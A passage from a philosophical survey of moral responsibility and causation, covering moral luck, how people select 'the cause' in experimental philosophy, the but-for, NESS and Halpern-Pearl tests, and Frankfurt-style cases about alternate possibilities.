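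Talbert's view also makes deviant causation less of a problem. The assassin whose shot woke the cassowary wanted the man dead and did his best to kill him, so Talbert thinks he deserves about as much blame as if the bullet had hit. If it turned out that he had planned to use the bird all along, that might make him responsible for a killing, but it would not show that he cared any less about his victim than he had seemed to.

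A defender of moral luck could reply that results affect how bad an intention was. Lang imagines that Dylan and Akira each choose one of two buttons at random, knowing only that either will injure someone. Dylan's button kills ten people, and Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang concludes that Dylan's intention was worse. Talbert agrees that Dylan's intention was more regrettable but denies that it showed greater disregard for others.

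Talbert still has to explain why people blame killers so much more than people who try to kill and fail. He suggests that a death draws attention to the killer's attitude, and that grief affects the resentment of the victim's family. If they learned that the victim had survived, their resentment might fade, though the attacker would deserve just as much of it. Talbert adds that people tend to read disregard into acts that turn out badly. This is plausible, but it means much ordinary blame is mistaken.

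### Only what is inside the agent

Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, defends the more general view that moral responsibility depends only on factors internal to the agent, such as their intentions, awareness and control over their choices. He compares three people who each try to hurt someone with a rock. Suzy's rock hits its target. The wind blows Billy's rock off course. Timmy sets out to throw, but the wind pushes his arm back and the rock never leaves his hand.

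Timmy is blameworthy even though he caused nothing he set out to cause. Whatever makes him blameworthy is also true of Suzy and Billy, and Demirtas sees no reason to mention where their rocks went when explaining why they are blameworthy. He therefore rejects even Zimmerman's compromise, on which an injury can be among the things Suzy is to blame for.

Demirtas also argues that letting results affect blame has unacceptable consequences when many people cause a death. If causing a death increases blame, he reasons, then a larger causal contribution should increase it more. Suppose an electromagnetic field protects a man, so that it takes a great many bullets to kill him. A great many assassins, unaware of the field or each other, each fire one bullet, and he dies. Each assassin made only a tiny contribution, so each would deserve barely more blame than someone who tried to kill him and failed.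 Demirtas rejects this conclusion because each assassin set out to kill a man and took part in killing him.

But a defender of moral luck need not accept that contributing to a harm adds blame in proportion to the contribution. Perhaps taking part in a killing adds the same amount of blame however many others take part. Demirtas calls this ad hoc, but people don't usually think someone is less of a murderer because he had an accomplice.

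Demirtas allows that Suzy may owe something that Billy and Timmy don't, such as making amends to the person she hurt. People can have duties like this without being to blame. Someone who hurries through heavy rain and accidentally knocks a stranger down should help the stranger up. So liability can depend on who caused a harm even if blameworthiness doesn't. Demirtas likewise argues that nobody is morally responsible for what AI systems do, because it is at most a consequence of people's actions, but that people may still owe reparations for the harm.

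### Does the death count?

Tiffany defends the intuition that Villanelle deserves more blame than Oxana because Eve died. The defence starts from a formula adapted from Robert Nozick and David Brink:

B ∝ W × R

B is the amount of blame a person deserves, W is how wrong their act was, and R is how responsible they were for it, from 0 to 1. Being young or acting under threat can reduce R. Tiffany doesn't think anyone can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula helps identify a gap in Zimmerman's argument. If Villanelle and Oxana had the same control, that may show that R is the same for both, but W could still differ. Suppose that Irina shoots at Eve intending only to wound her. She has as much control as the other two, but she deserves less blame because her act is less wrong.

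Tiffany thinks W does differ between Villanelle and Oxana, because what people do depends partly on the results. For example, a batter has not hit a home run if a fielder reaches over the wall and catches the ball. Villanelle killed someone and Oxana only tried to, and Tiffany considers killing worse.

In another example, Villanelle shoots a dancer in the leg, while Oxana tries to do the same to a second dancer but fails. Two years later, the second dancer is a principal with the Joffrey Ballet, and the first is serving drinks in the lobby. Tiffany thinks it is fitting for the injured dancer to seethe with resentment in a way that would not be fitting for the other. Talbert would also expect the injured dancer to feel more resentment, so the example doesn't settle their disagreement about whether her attacker deserves more of it.

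Another argument concerns unfinished attempts. Suppose Dasha did reach the bar and joined the bet. She is determined to kill Eve and has begun to track Eve's daily routine when the police arrest her on unrelated charges. Tiffany thinks Dasha's quality of will is as poor as Oxana's, but she is less blameworthy because she has done less. If so, luck in her opportunities has reduced the blame she deserves, and Tiffany sees no good reason to accept that this kind of luck affects blame while denying that luck in results does.

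Talbert could reply that there is an internal difference between Oxana and Dasha. Oxana stuck to her intention until she pulled the trigger, while Dasha still had many chances to change her mind. Tiffany offers no argument against those who think people are blameworthy only for what goes on in their minds, and accepts that the debate may come down to "the dull thud of clashing intuitions".

### Other causes and the robber's blame

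The disagreement matters when someone tries to reduce a wrongdoer's blame by pointing to other causes. Suppose the robber from the earlier example says that his parents and the council helped to cause the robbery. If Talbert or Demirtas is right, causing the robbery adds nothing to the blame he deserves, so sharing the causation with others does not reduce it. He was just as willing to rob the woman however many other people made it possible. By the same reasoning, his accuser cannot show that he deserves more blame just by insisting that the robbery would not have happened without him, though that fact may be evidence of what he intended.

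Zimmerman holds that the causes affect whether the robber is to blame for the robbery itself, but not how much blame he deserves. In Sartorio's button case, several people can be responsible for a harm that none of them individually caused, but the case leaves open how much responsibility each one bears.

If Tiffany is right, the robbery does add to the robber's blame, so it might matter how much of the robbery was his doing. But he would still need to show that other people's contributions made his act less wrong or made him less responsible for it. We can't tell from the formula whether a robbery becomes less wrong when the council has left the street lights off.

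## Does picking out "the cause" already involve a moral judgement?

When a woman is robbed on her way home, the robbery depends on the robber's decision, the dark street and her route, but most people asked what caused it would name the robber. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call this habit causal selection. In one of their examples, an email would not have been sent if its author had not hit "send", but it also depended on the electricity supply, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. Every harm likewise has many necessary conditions, but people name one or two as causes and ignore the rest.

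If people choose the cause from the list by looking for someone who did wrong, then "he caused it" already contains some of the blame it is supposed to support.

### Causes and background conditions

John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that there is no scientific basis for singling out one condition as "the cause". Suppose a man dies after eating a certain dish, and would have lived if he had not eaten it. People will say that the dish caused his death, but the death also depended on his constitution and his state of health that day. For Mill, the real cause is the whole collection of conditions, and people are capricious in choosing one of them to call the cause. Lewis declined to explain the choice. He called the principles behind it "invidious discrimination" and set out to analyse what makes something one of the causes, whether or not anyone would mention it.

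Hart and his fellow lawyer Tony Honoré thought that when people pick out "the cause", they choose either something abnormal in the circumstances or a deliberate human act. A woman whose husband has a stomach ulcer may say that parsnips caused his indigestion, since he always has the ulcer but doesn't always eat parsnips. His doctor, who sees many people digest parsnips without trouble, may say that the ulcer caused it. If an enemy who knew about the ulcer had slipped the parsnips into his soup, both the woman and the doctor would presumably say that the enemy caused it.

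"Abnormal" can mean rare, but it can also mean contrary to a rule or a duty. If Selma's neighbour is forgetful, his failure to water her flowers was no more unusual than the queen of Sweden's failure to water them. People still say that only his failure caused the flowers to die, because he had promised to water them.

J. L. Mackie called the conditions that people take for granted when looking for a cause the "causal field". When A shoots V, we normally hold fixed the laws of physics, the distance between them and the fact that V isn't wearing a bulletproof vest, and we ask what made the difference against that background. A vest designer might hold the shot fixed instead. But Mackie argued in 1955 that when we are deciding who is responsible, we can't freely choose the field, which depends on "our moral expectations, our views about what is normal and proper".

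### The cocaine and the missing pen

Joel Feinberg thought that people may name a cause to explain what happened, to find something they could change next time, or to blame somebody. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) tested whether blame affects people's judgements about causes when the physical events stay the same.

He gave 174 psychology students a story about John, who drives at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone and hits another car at an intersection, breaking the other driver's collarbone and arm. John was hurrying home to hide something from his parents. Half the students read that it was an anniversary present, and the other half read that it was a vial of cocaine. Every version also included another possible cause: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or the other driver's failure to stop. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident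 was".

Of the 87 students who read about the present, 43 named John, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine. When the other driver had ignored a stop sign, 8 of 29 named John in the present version and 17 of 29 in the cocaine version. The students also rated how far John was a cause on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference there was smaller, with an average of 5.70 for the present and 6.50 for the cocaine. So the motive had more influence on whether they named John than on how much of a cause they thought he was.

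Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published a similar result in 2008, using a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take one. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

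Since both groups typically take pens, neither act is rare, and the receptionist would have had a pen if either person hadn't taken one. But on average, the 18 undergraduates who read the story agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did. The sample was very small, but Bebb and Beebee cite more than a dozen later papers that confirm the finding, many of them using new stories, and describe it as one of the most robust results in experimental philosophy.

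Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, replicated the effect but found a limit to it. In their version, some participants read that faculty members may use the pens and assistants may not, and others read the reverse. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that Professor Smith "caused the problem" was 5.32 when he broke the rule and 3.70 when he did not. But the rule made no significant difference to agreement that he "took a pen from the receptionist's desk" (5.82 and 5.97), although taking a pen also causes something to happen.

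Schwenkler and Sievers tried other causal verbs. In many cases the effect did not appear, but it did with verbs that themselves suggest something bad. They concluded that people often use "caused" to assign responsibility, and not only to describe what happened. The pen comparison is not quite like for like, as they acknowledge, because the receptionist's problem needed two people's acts and the taking of a pen needed only one. They also excluded 55 of the 126 participants for failing a comprehension check.

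### Why rules affect the answer

Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe proposed in 2009 that rules change which alternatives come to mind. When people read that Professor Smith broke a rule, they imagine him keeping it. There would then still be a pen on the desk, so they judge that his act made the difference. The assistant broke no rule, so they don't imagine her leaving the pen, and they overlook that this would have helped just as much.

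This way of thinking could be useful, since persuading the faculty to follow the rule is a sensible place to start if the receptionist wants to have pens in future. Knobe also argued that moral judgement is part of how people work out what caused what, rather than something that interferes with an otherwise scientific ability. The proposal also covers cases without a wrongdoer. People say that lightning, not oxygen, caused a forest fire, presumably because a forest without lightning is easier to imagine than a forest without air.

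Alicke's explanation is that people want to blame John, so they reach that verdict first and then exaggerate his causal role to justify it. If Alicke is right, the effect is a mistake.

Justin Sytsma and his collaborators think people are usually not making a mistake when their moral judgements affect what they call a cause. In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) hold that people who say that someone caused an outcome typically mean something closer to "is responsible for it". On this view, the students used the word correctly, and philosophers were wrong to assume that its ordinary meaning is purely descriptive.

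The cocaine case seems to support Alicke, because what John was hiding had nothing to do with how the cars collided. But the students may have inferred other things about John from the cocaine. Sytsma (2019), in *The Character of Causation*, reports that people also take the man with the cocaine to be a worse driver, which would be relevant to his responsibility for a crash. In Sytsma's experiments, information about character made a difference only when people inferred something relevant from it, such as that the person knew what would happen or wanted it to happen.

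Those inferences may also be biased. In five experiments with 1,446 participants, Strohmaier and Kneer found that people judged morally bad directors to have brought about a harmful side effect more knowingly and intentionally than morally good ones. If people are too ready to believe that a bad person knew what would happen, then the bias is still present, but in the judgement about knowledge rather than the judgement about causes.

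### Green caps

A cleaner test would use a rule so irrelevant to the harm that breaking it could not sensibly affect anyone's responsibility. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, ran five experiments of this kind with 2,688 participants. In one story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It ignites when it touches Mark's cigarette, injuring several people.

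One group of participants read a version without a rule. Other groups read that the festival had banned smoking, that it had banned going topless and Mark came in his underwear, or that it had asked everyone to wear a green cap for a world record attempt and Mark decided not to. All groups rated their agreement with "Mark caused the injuries". A separate set of participants read the version without a rule next to one of the others and rated both. The table gives the effect of each rule as the difference between the average ratings with and without it, in standard deviations.

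| Rule that Mark broke | Participants read one version | Participants compared two versions |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Wear a green cap | 0.45 | 0.04 |

When people read only one version, even the missing cap made Mark seem more of a cause. When they could compare two versions, the effects of the cap and the underwear almost disappeared. More than 80% gave the same causal rating with and without the rule about caps, but only about a third did so with the smoking ban. A second story, about a fire that starts in some rubbish bags, gave similar results. The silly rule in that story required tenants to tie their bags with a sailor's knot.

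Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation can account for the effect of the smoking ban, because if Mark had obeyed it, there would have been no cigarette to light the powder. It does not account for the effects of the other two rules, because the fire would still have started if Mark had worn a green cap. Sytsma's explanation could still be right if people thought that a man who ignores rules about caps is generally careless and should have foreseen an accident. Güver and Kneer therefore asked some participants, before they learned of any accident, how foreseeable one was. Mark's breaking a silly rule did not affect their answers, but it still raised their ratings of how much he caused the harm.

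So Alicke seems to be right about silly rules. The smoking ban is different, because most people still thought it mattered after comparing the two versions, and a judgement that people keep on reflection is hard to dismiss as a slip. Bebb and Beebee doubt that experiments alone can settle whether the judgement is a mistake. Calling it a mistake assumes that the ordinary idea of a cause has nothing to do with norms, which is the point in dispute.

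The results for single stories are still worrying in practice, because a juror normally hears one version of one case, and green caps mattered in that situation.

### Is it circular to blame someone for being "the cause"?

Suppose the receptionist blames Professor Smith for her problem. When a colleague asks why she blames him and not the assistant, she replies that he caused it. But the problem depended on both of them. If she calls only Smith the cause because he broke the rule, her reason for blaming him already relies on the judgement that he did wrong. A colleague who thinks the rule is unfair, and that faculty members have as much right to the pens as anyone, will not agree that Smith caused the problem any more than the assistant did. Her reply gives this colleague no new reason to blame Smith.

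The seriousness of the circularity depends on why people select causes as they do. It is worst if Alicke is right, because then her wish to blame Smith produced the causal judgement that she now offers as evidence against him. If Sytsma is right, "he caused it" means nearly the same as "he is responsible for it", and she has mostly repeated herself. Her judgement is easier to defend on Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation, because the rule drew her attention to the fact that she would have had a pen if Smith had obeyed. But it also drew her attention away from an equally real fact about the assistant.

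She might reply that breaking a rule is not the same as being to blame. The rule existed before the pens ran out, and Smith might have broken it innocently if he had just joined the department and nobody had told him about it. She could then use the rule to identify the cause, and use what Smith knew to decide whether to blame him. Fearnley (2023), in *What Would Have Been and What Should Have Been*, defends a general view that would allow this, on which causal facts depend partly on moral facts and moral facts depend partly on causal ones. For example, the neighbour's promise to water Selma's flowers could help to make his failure to do so a cause of their death, and this could help to make him responsible for it. This is not circular, because whether he promised does not depend on what killed the flowers.

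This is a fair reply, but it doesn't make the causal claim independent of morality. Someone who doubted that the promise was binding would also doubt the causal claim. People's judgements also seem to follow fault more closely than the reply suggests. Güver and Kneer cite work by Kirfel and Phillips in which people did not treat someone who broke a rule unknowingly as more of a cause than someone who kept it. Kirfel and Phillips explain this in terms of alternatives, but we would also expect it if people were looking for someone to blame.

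### "It's raining here"

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman agrees with Mackie that moral expectations help to fix the causal field, but he denies that this makes causation a moral matter. He compares causal claims to the sentence "It's raining here". The word "here" determines which place the sentence is about, but whether it is raining there depends only on the weather. Similarly, norms settle what a speaker is holding fixed, and therefore which causal claim the speaker is making, but they need not affect whether that claim is true.

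In the pen case, suppose we hold fixed that the assistant takes a pen, because the rules permit it. Smith's act was then enough to leave the desk empty. If we instead hold fixed that Smith takes a pen, the assistant's act was enough. Both claims are true, and the rule explains only why the receptionist makes the claim about Smith.

Bebb and Beebee describe a related view, on which every causal claim involves a comparison that the speaker may leave unstated. Suppose an assassin kills a man with 25 milligrams of a poison when 20 would have been enough. A prosecutor can truthfully say that the dose caused his death, because the comparison is with giving him no poison. The assassin, thinking about the poison she wasted, can truthfully say that using 25 milligrams rather than 20 made no difference to whether he died. The two do not disagree about what the poison did. This view doesn't explain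 the pen case so easily, since the obvious comparison for both people is with not taking a pen.

Kaiserman's reply does preserve the important point that causal claims can be wrong whatever anyone's norms are. Even if the festival had made caps compulsory on pain of expulsion, Mark's bare head would have done nothing to light the powder. Anyone who accused him of helping to cause the injuries by not wearing a cap would be making a factual error, and he could point it out without arguing about morality.

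But the reply does not help an accuser who has to choose between several true claims. Suppose a speeding motorist hits a pedestrian who was looking at her phone. Two witnesses agree on these facts, and that she would have been unhurt if he had driven more slowly or if she had looked up. One says that his speeding caused her injuries, and the other says that her inattention did. On Kaiserman's account, they can agree on all the causal facts but are making different claims, because one takes it for granted that pedestrians are sometimes distracted and the other that people drive fast on that road.

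To decide which of them has picked the right background for assigning responsibility, we need to know what drivers and pedestrians owe each other. Once someone has made that argument, calling the speeding "the cause" adds little to it except emphasis. (Whether her inattention reduces what the driver has to answer for is a separate matter.)

An accuser could avoid the problem by using "cause" in Lewis's unselective sense, in which the speeding and the inattention are both causes. The causal claim is then independent of any moral judgement, and it takes evidence to establish. But it is also as true of the pedestrian as of the motorist, which brings back the proliferation objection. Calling the robber "the cause" of the robbery does single him out from his victim, but only if we assume that people may walk home by any route they like and may not rob each other.

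## Must the harm have depended on what the person did?

Someone accused of a harm can use the but-for test as a defence by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. In *Two Assassins*, A and B can both use this defence, because each can say that the other's bullet would have killed V. Neither shot passes the test, so the test seems to imply that nobody killed V, even though both bullets hit him.

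The but-for test fails in another way in a standard puzzle about two children, also called Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the breakage didn't depend on her throw. This is a case of preemption, in which one act brings about an outcome and so prevents another act from bringing it about. The test correctly implies that Billy didn't cause the breakage, but it wrongly implies that Suzy didn't either.

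The bottle would not have broken at exactly that moment without Suzy, but if tiny differences of timing are enough to make something a cause, far too many things become causes. A breeze that slowed her rock by a hundredth of a second would also be a cause of the breakage.

### Chains of dependence

Lewis's repair was to say that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before, even if the last doesn't depend on the first.

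This works for some cases of preemption. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, describe an assassin who poisons a man in the morning, so that he dies late in the afternoon. A second assassin has a chance to shoot the man after lunch, but notices signs of the poison and leaves him alone. The death doesn't depend on the poisoning, because without it the second assassin would have fired. But the death does depend on the poison in the man's blood at four o'clock, when the second assassin has gone home. Lewis holds the past fixed, so if the poison had vanished at four, the second assassin would still have gone home. The presence of the poison at four depends in turn on the poisoning, so the chain is complete and the poisoner caused the death.

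There is no such chain from Suzy to the broken bottle, because Billy's rock stays in the air until the bottle breaks. If Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle. Chains don't help with *Two Assassins* either, since if either bullet had vanished in flight, the other would still have killed the victim. Lewis set aside symmetrical cases like this because he had no firm opinion about what caused what, but a theory of blame can hardly set them aside too.

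### Necessary for a sufficient set

Under the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and together guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough. Hart and Honoré stated a version of the test in 1959, and the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed it.

In *Two Assassins*, one such set contains A's shot, V's position and the other circumstances that made the shot deadly, but not B's shot. This set guarantees V's death, but would not without A's shot, so A's shot is a cause. B's shot is a cause for the same reason. Braham and van Hees give another example, in which three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger when any two could have managed. No walker's help passes the but-for test, but each walker belongs to a pair that was enough to lift the tree.

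If we apply the NESS test carelessly to Suzy and Billy, Billy counts as a cause too, since a perfectly aimed throw seems enough to break a bottle. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) avoids this by applying the test one step at a time. Suzy's throw was enough for her rock to hit the bottle, and the hit was enough to shatter it. Billy's throw could have shattered the bottle only if his rock had hit it, which never happened.

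But tracing causation step by step can also lead to absurd results. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Because Suzy didn't throw, her rock didn't hit the bottle, which left it intact for Billy's rock to shatter. Each step passes the NESS test, so Suzy seems to have caused the breakage by not throwing. Lewis's chains give the same result if failures to act can be links in them.

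Beckers therefore adds a comparison with what the person could have done instead. An act is not a cause if every alternative would have led to the outcome through the same steps or some of them. Suzy's not throwing led to the breakage through two steps, whether her rock hit and then whether Billy's did. If she had thrown, the bottle would have broken through the first step alone, so her not throwing isn't a cause. When she does throw, her throw is still a cause, because the alternative would have needed the second step as well.

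### Dependence with some facts held fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the idea of dependence but changed the circumstances in which to look for it. Their method starts with a list of variables and rules connecting them. For the bottle, the rules are:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

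The original definition, from 2001, tested whether the outcome would have depended on the act in some contingency, even one that did not occur. If Billy had not thrown, the breakage would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw counted as a cause. Extra restrictions kept Billy's throw from counting as a cause too, but they were not strict enough. Suppose one man loads a gun for a second man, who never fires it, and a third man shoots a prisoner with his own gun. The original definition made loading the unused gun a cause of the prisoner's death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not.

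Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows only contingencies that hold some facts as they actually were. In plain words, his three conditions for a cause are:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some choice of facts (possibly none) such that, if we hold them fixed and change the act, the outcome doesn't happen.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing is not a further cause.

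To show that Suzy's throw caused the breakage, we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we then take away her throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so condition 2 holds. If we instead take away Billy's throw, there is no fact we could hold fixed that would save the bottle, because Suzy's rock did hit it.

The situation in which Suzy's throw makes a difference is strange, because Billy's well-aimed rock fails to hit a bottle standing in its way. Halpern defends using this situation by saying that it matches how people argue about the case. They say Suzy broke the bottle because her rock hit it and Billy's didn't.

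In *Two Assassins*, neither shot satisfies condition 2 alone. We have to take away both shots to save V, so the two shots together are the cause, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. The definition treats Anna and Ben's unpressed buttons the same way. The two failures together caused the explosion, which is close to what Sartorio says. But the definition also makes Anna's failure part of a cause when the other button jams, so it can't explain why she would be responsible in one case and not the other.

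The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition often agree. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time, and all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered meet those conditions. But the choice of definition sometimes affects who gets the blame. In an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, which Beckers discusses, a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone. They all fire at once, and any one bullet would have been enough to kill. If the leader had not decided to shoot, nobody would have, so the death depends on him alone. Halpern's 2015 definition makes him the only cause, and condition 3 then rules out adding his followers. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. On Beckers's definition, every member of the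 gang is a cause.

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and that the best he can do is show that his is useful. He also shows that the answer can change with the choice of variables. In a model of two overlapping fires, adding a variable for whether lightning, a match or both started the blaze changes the lightning and the match from parts of a cause to causes under his definition. So the definitions are more useful for explaining why "it would have happened anyway" doesn't disprove causation than for deciding exactly who caused what in every case.

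### Jones and Black

Dependence may also matter at an earlier stage, between the person and the act. It seems unfair to blame someone for an act they could not have avoided. The underlying idea is that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

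Frankfurt begins with Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make him do it, but he acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part. Frankfurt thinks Jones is just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. But a defender of the principle can say that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

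So Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal his intentions. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against the act, Black will force him into it by hypnosis or manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be odd to excuse him because of a man who never interfered.

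Frankfurt's explanation is that Black had nothing to do with why Jones acted. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. When we accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse, we assume it explains what the person did. Frankfurt therefore proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

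### Could Jones have done something else after all?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) surveys many objections. Some philosophers point out that Jones keeps his general ability to choose differently, much as a healthy driver stranded in the wilderness without a car can still drive. Nobody doubted that Jones has a normal mind, but he has no way to use this ability while Black is watching.

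Others say that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have failed to do the act *on his own*, in which case Black would have made him do it. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they can explain why Jones is responsible. If Jones had taken this one, Black would have controlled what he did, and that isn't the kind of alternative we mean when we tell someone that he should have acted differently.

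Robert Kane, David Widerker and others raise a more troublesome objection, about how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. He might rely on a sign, such as a twitch. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined what Jones would decide, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after Black saw it. Either way, the case doesn't show what Frankfurt wanted it to show, that someone can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise.

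Alfred Mele and David Robb designed a case to avoid this dilemma in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998). Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce a particular decision at a set time unless Jones makes that decision himself at that moment, so Black needs no earlier sign of what Jones will decide. Jones decides on his own, but he could not have decided anything else. Critics reply that a brain in which every other decision is impossible looks a lot like a brain whose decision is already determined.

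Not all philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism accept Frankfurt's argument. Kadri Vihvelin, for example, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that his stories should not change the mind of anyone who already believes the principle. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends a weaker requirement, that there has been *some* occasion on which the person could have acted otherwise. Black would threaten this requirement only if he watched Jones all his life, rather than on one afternoon.

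Much of this dispute is avoidable, however, when the question is responsibility for harms. Beckers adapts the story so that Jones poisons Smith, and Black would otherwise have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith. Suppose instead that Black leaves Jones's mind alone, waits to see whether Smith drinks the poison, and will shoot Smith himself if he doesn't. Jones can now decide freely whether to poison Smith, and there is no sign or brain device, but Smith will die whatever Jones decides. If Jones poisons him, Jones seems plainly responsible for the death. So a person can be responsible for a *harm* they could not have prevented, even if responsibility for an *act* requires an alternative.

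### Only the actual causes

Sartorio extends Frankfurt's explanation. On her view, whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the act. Possible interventions are relevant only if we can learn something about those causes from them.

This may seem to leave out an important difference between an ordinary drug user, who would stop if given a good enough reason, and a helpless addict, who would not. Fischer and Ravizza describe the difference roughly in terms of what would have happened, by asking how the process behind the act would respond to other reasons. Sartorio instead counts the absence of reasons among the causes of the act. The ordinary user takes the drug partly because there is no strong reason not to, whereas the addict's craving drives him to take it whether or not there is one.

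Another of Frankfurt's cases shows the difference between the two views. A man takes a drug for pleasure, not knowing that he is addicted and that his addiction would have made him take it even if he had had a strong reason to refrain. His act therefore doesn't depend on the absence of such a reason. Sartorio can still say that this absence helped to cause his act, just as Suzy's throw broke the bottle although the bottle would have broken without it. Her view therefore needs an account of causation that works without simple dependence, and it can't be clearer than our understanding of how an absence can be a cause.

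### Failing to act

Dependence seems to matter more for failures to act than for actions. In an example from van Inwagen, Bob sees a man being robbed outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Unknown to him, every phone in the city is dead. Bob may be to blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the police not getting a call. Similarly, a man who ignores a drowning child shows how little he cares about her, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for her death if, unknown to him, sharks would have kept him from saving her.

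Fischer and Ravizza concluded in 1991 that responsibility for an act doesn't require the freedom to refrain, while responsibility for an omission does require the freedom to act. One reason for the difference could be that a physical process usually connects an action to the harm. The poison travels from Jones's hand to Smith's stomach whether or not Black is waiting outside with a gun. No such process connects the man on the beach to the child's death. The main thing that could connect him to it is that she would have lived if he had swum out, which isn't true when there are sharks in the water.

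They later withdrew the claim, and cases like this one suggest why. Luke, a lazy lifeguard, watches a swimmer drown and doesn't consider helping. If he had considered it, an overwhelming fear would have paralysed him, but he doesn't know this and the fear never arises. We can blame Bob for not trying to call because he could have tried, whereas Luke could not even have tried to help. Yet Luke's fear seems as irrelevant to his failure as Black was to Jones's act, so many people will still blame him for that failure. Someone who insists that blame for an omission requires an alternative has to say that Luke is to blame only for his indifference.

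Anna's failure to press her button is another exception, if Sartorio is right that Anna is responsible for the explosion. She could not have prevented it alone, but only because Ben was neglecting the same duty. So when an omission made no difference, we need to know why, because an obstacle like a shark is a better excuse than a colleague's neglect of the same duty.

### "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have"

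William Rowe imagines a train heading for a safe stopping place. You throw a switch that sends it down another track, where it kills a dog. Peter was standing by to throw the switch if you didn't, so the dog would have died in any case. Rowe thinks you caused the dog's death and are responsible for it.

The replacement excuse is true here, but it can't show that you didn't cause the death, because causation doesn't require dependence. Peter, like Black, does nothing, and if you didn't know about him or didn't care, the excuse doesn't help to explain why you threw the switch either.

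The dog's owner resents you for killing the dog, and you did kill it, even if you are responsible only for *how* it died and not for the fact *that* it died. You might argue for this distinction on the grounds that the dog was going to die whatever you did. Van Inwagen has defended a principle of this kind, on which nobody is responsible for a state of affairs they could not have prevented.

The excuse has another awkward consequence when several wrongdoers can each use it. Beckers imagines a firing squad of ten highly trained soldiers. Each is sure that the others will shoot, so each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died even if he had not fired. If that were enough to avoid responsibility, nobody would be responsible for the death, and a person could escape blame for a killing by recruiting reliable accomplices.

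There are still situations in which a replacement matters. Suppose a vet puts down a healthy dog because its owner will otherwise drown it. The vet caused the death and doesn't deny it. She offers a justification, which is that the alternative was worse for the dog, and this was also her reason for acting. Someone who would have killed the dog anyway, and only later learned about the owner's plan, can't say the same. (Psychologists have also tested whether people hold a replaceable wrongdoer less responsible, but that is a different matter from whether they should.)

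### Could the person have stayed out of it?

If the harm need not depend on the act, there might seem to be no role left for "what if?" in judgements of responsibility. Braham and van Hees keep one by changing what the person had to be able to avoid. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- the act was the person's own autonomous choice;
- it contributed to the outcome, according to the NESS test;
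- the person had a reasonable opportunity to do something less likely to contribute.

They make the last condition precise with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They count the ways the other people might feasibly act in which a given choice would *not* contribute to the outcome, and call this number the choice's avoidance potential. A person who contributed to the outcome is responsible for it if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the choice they made.

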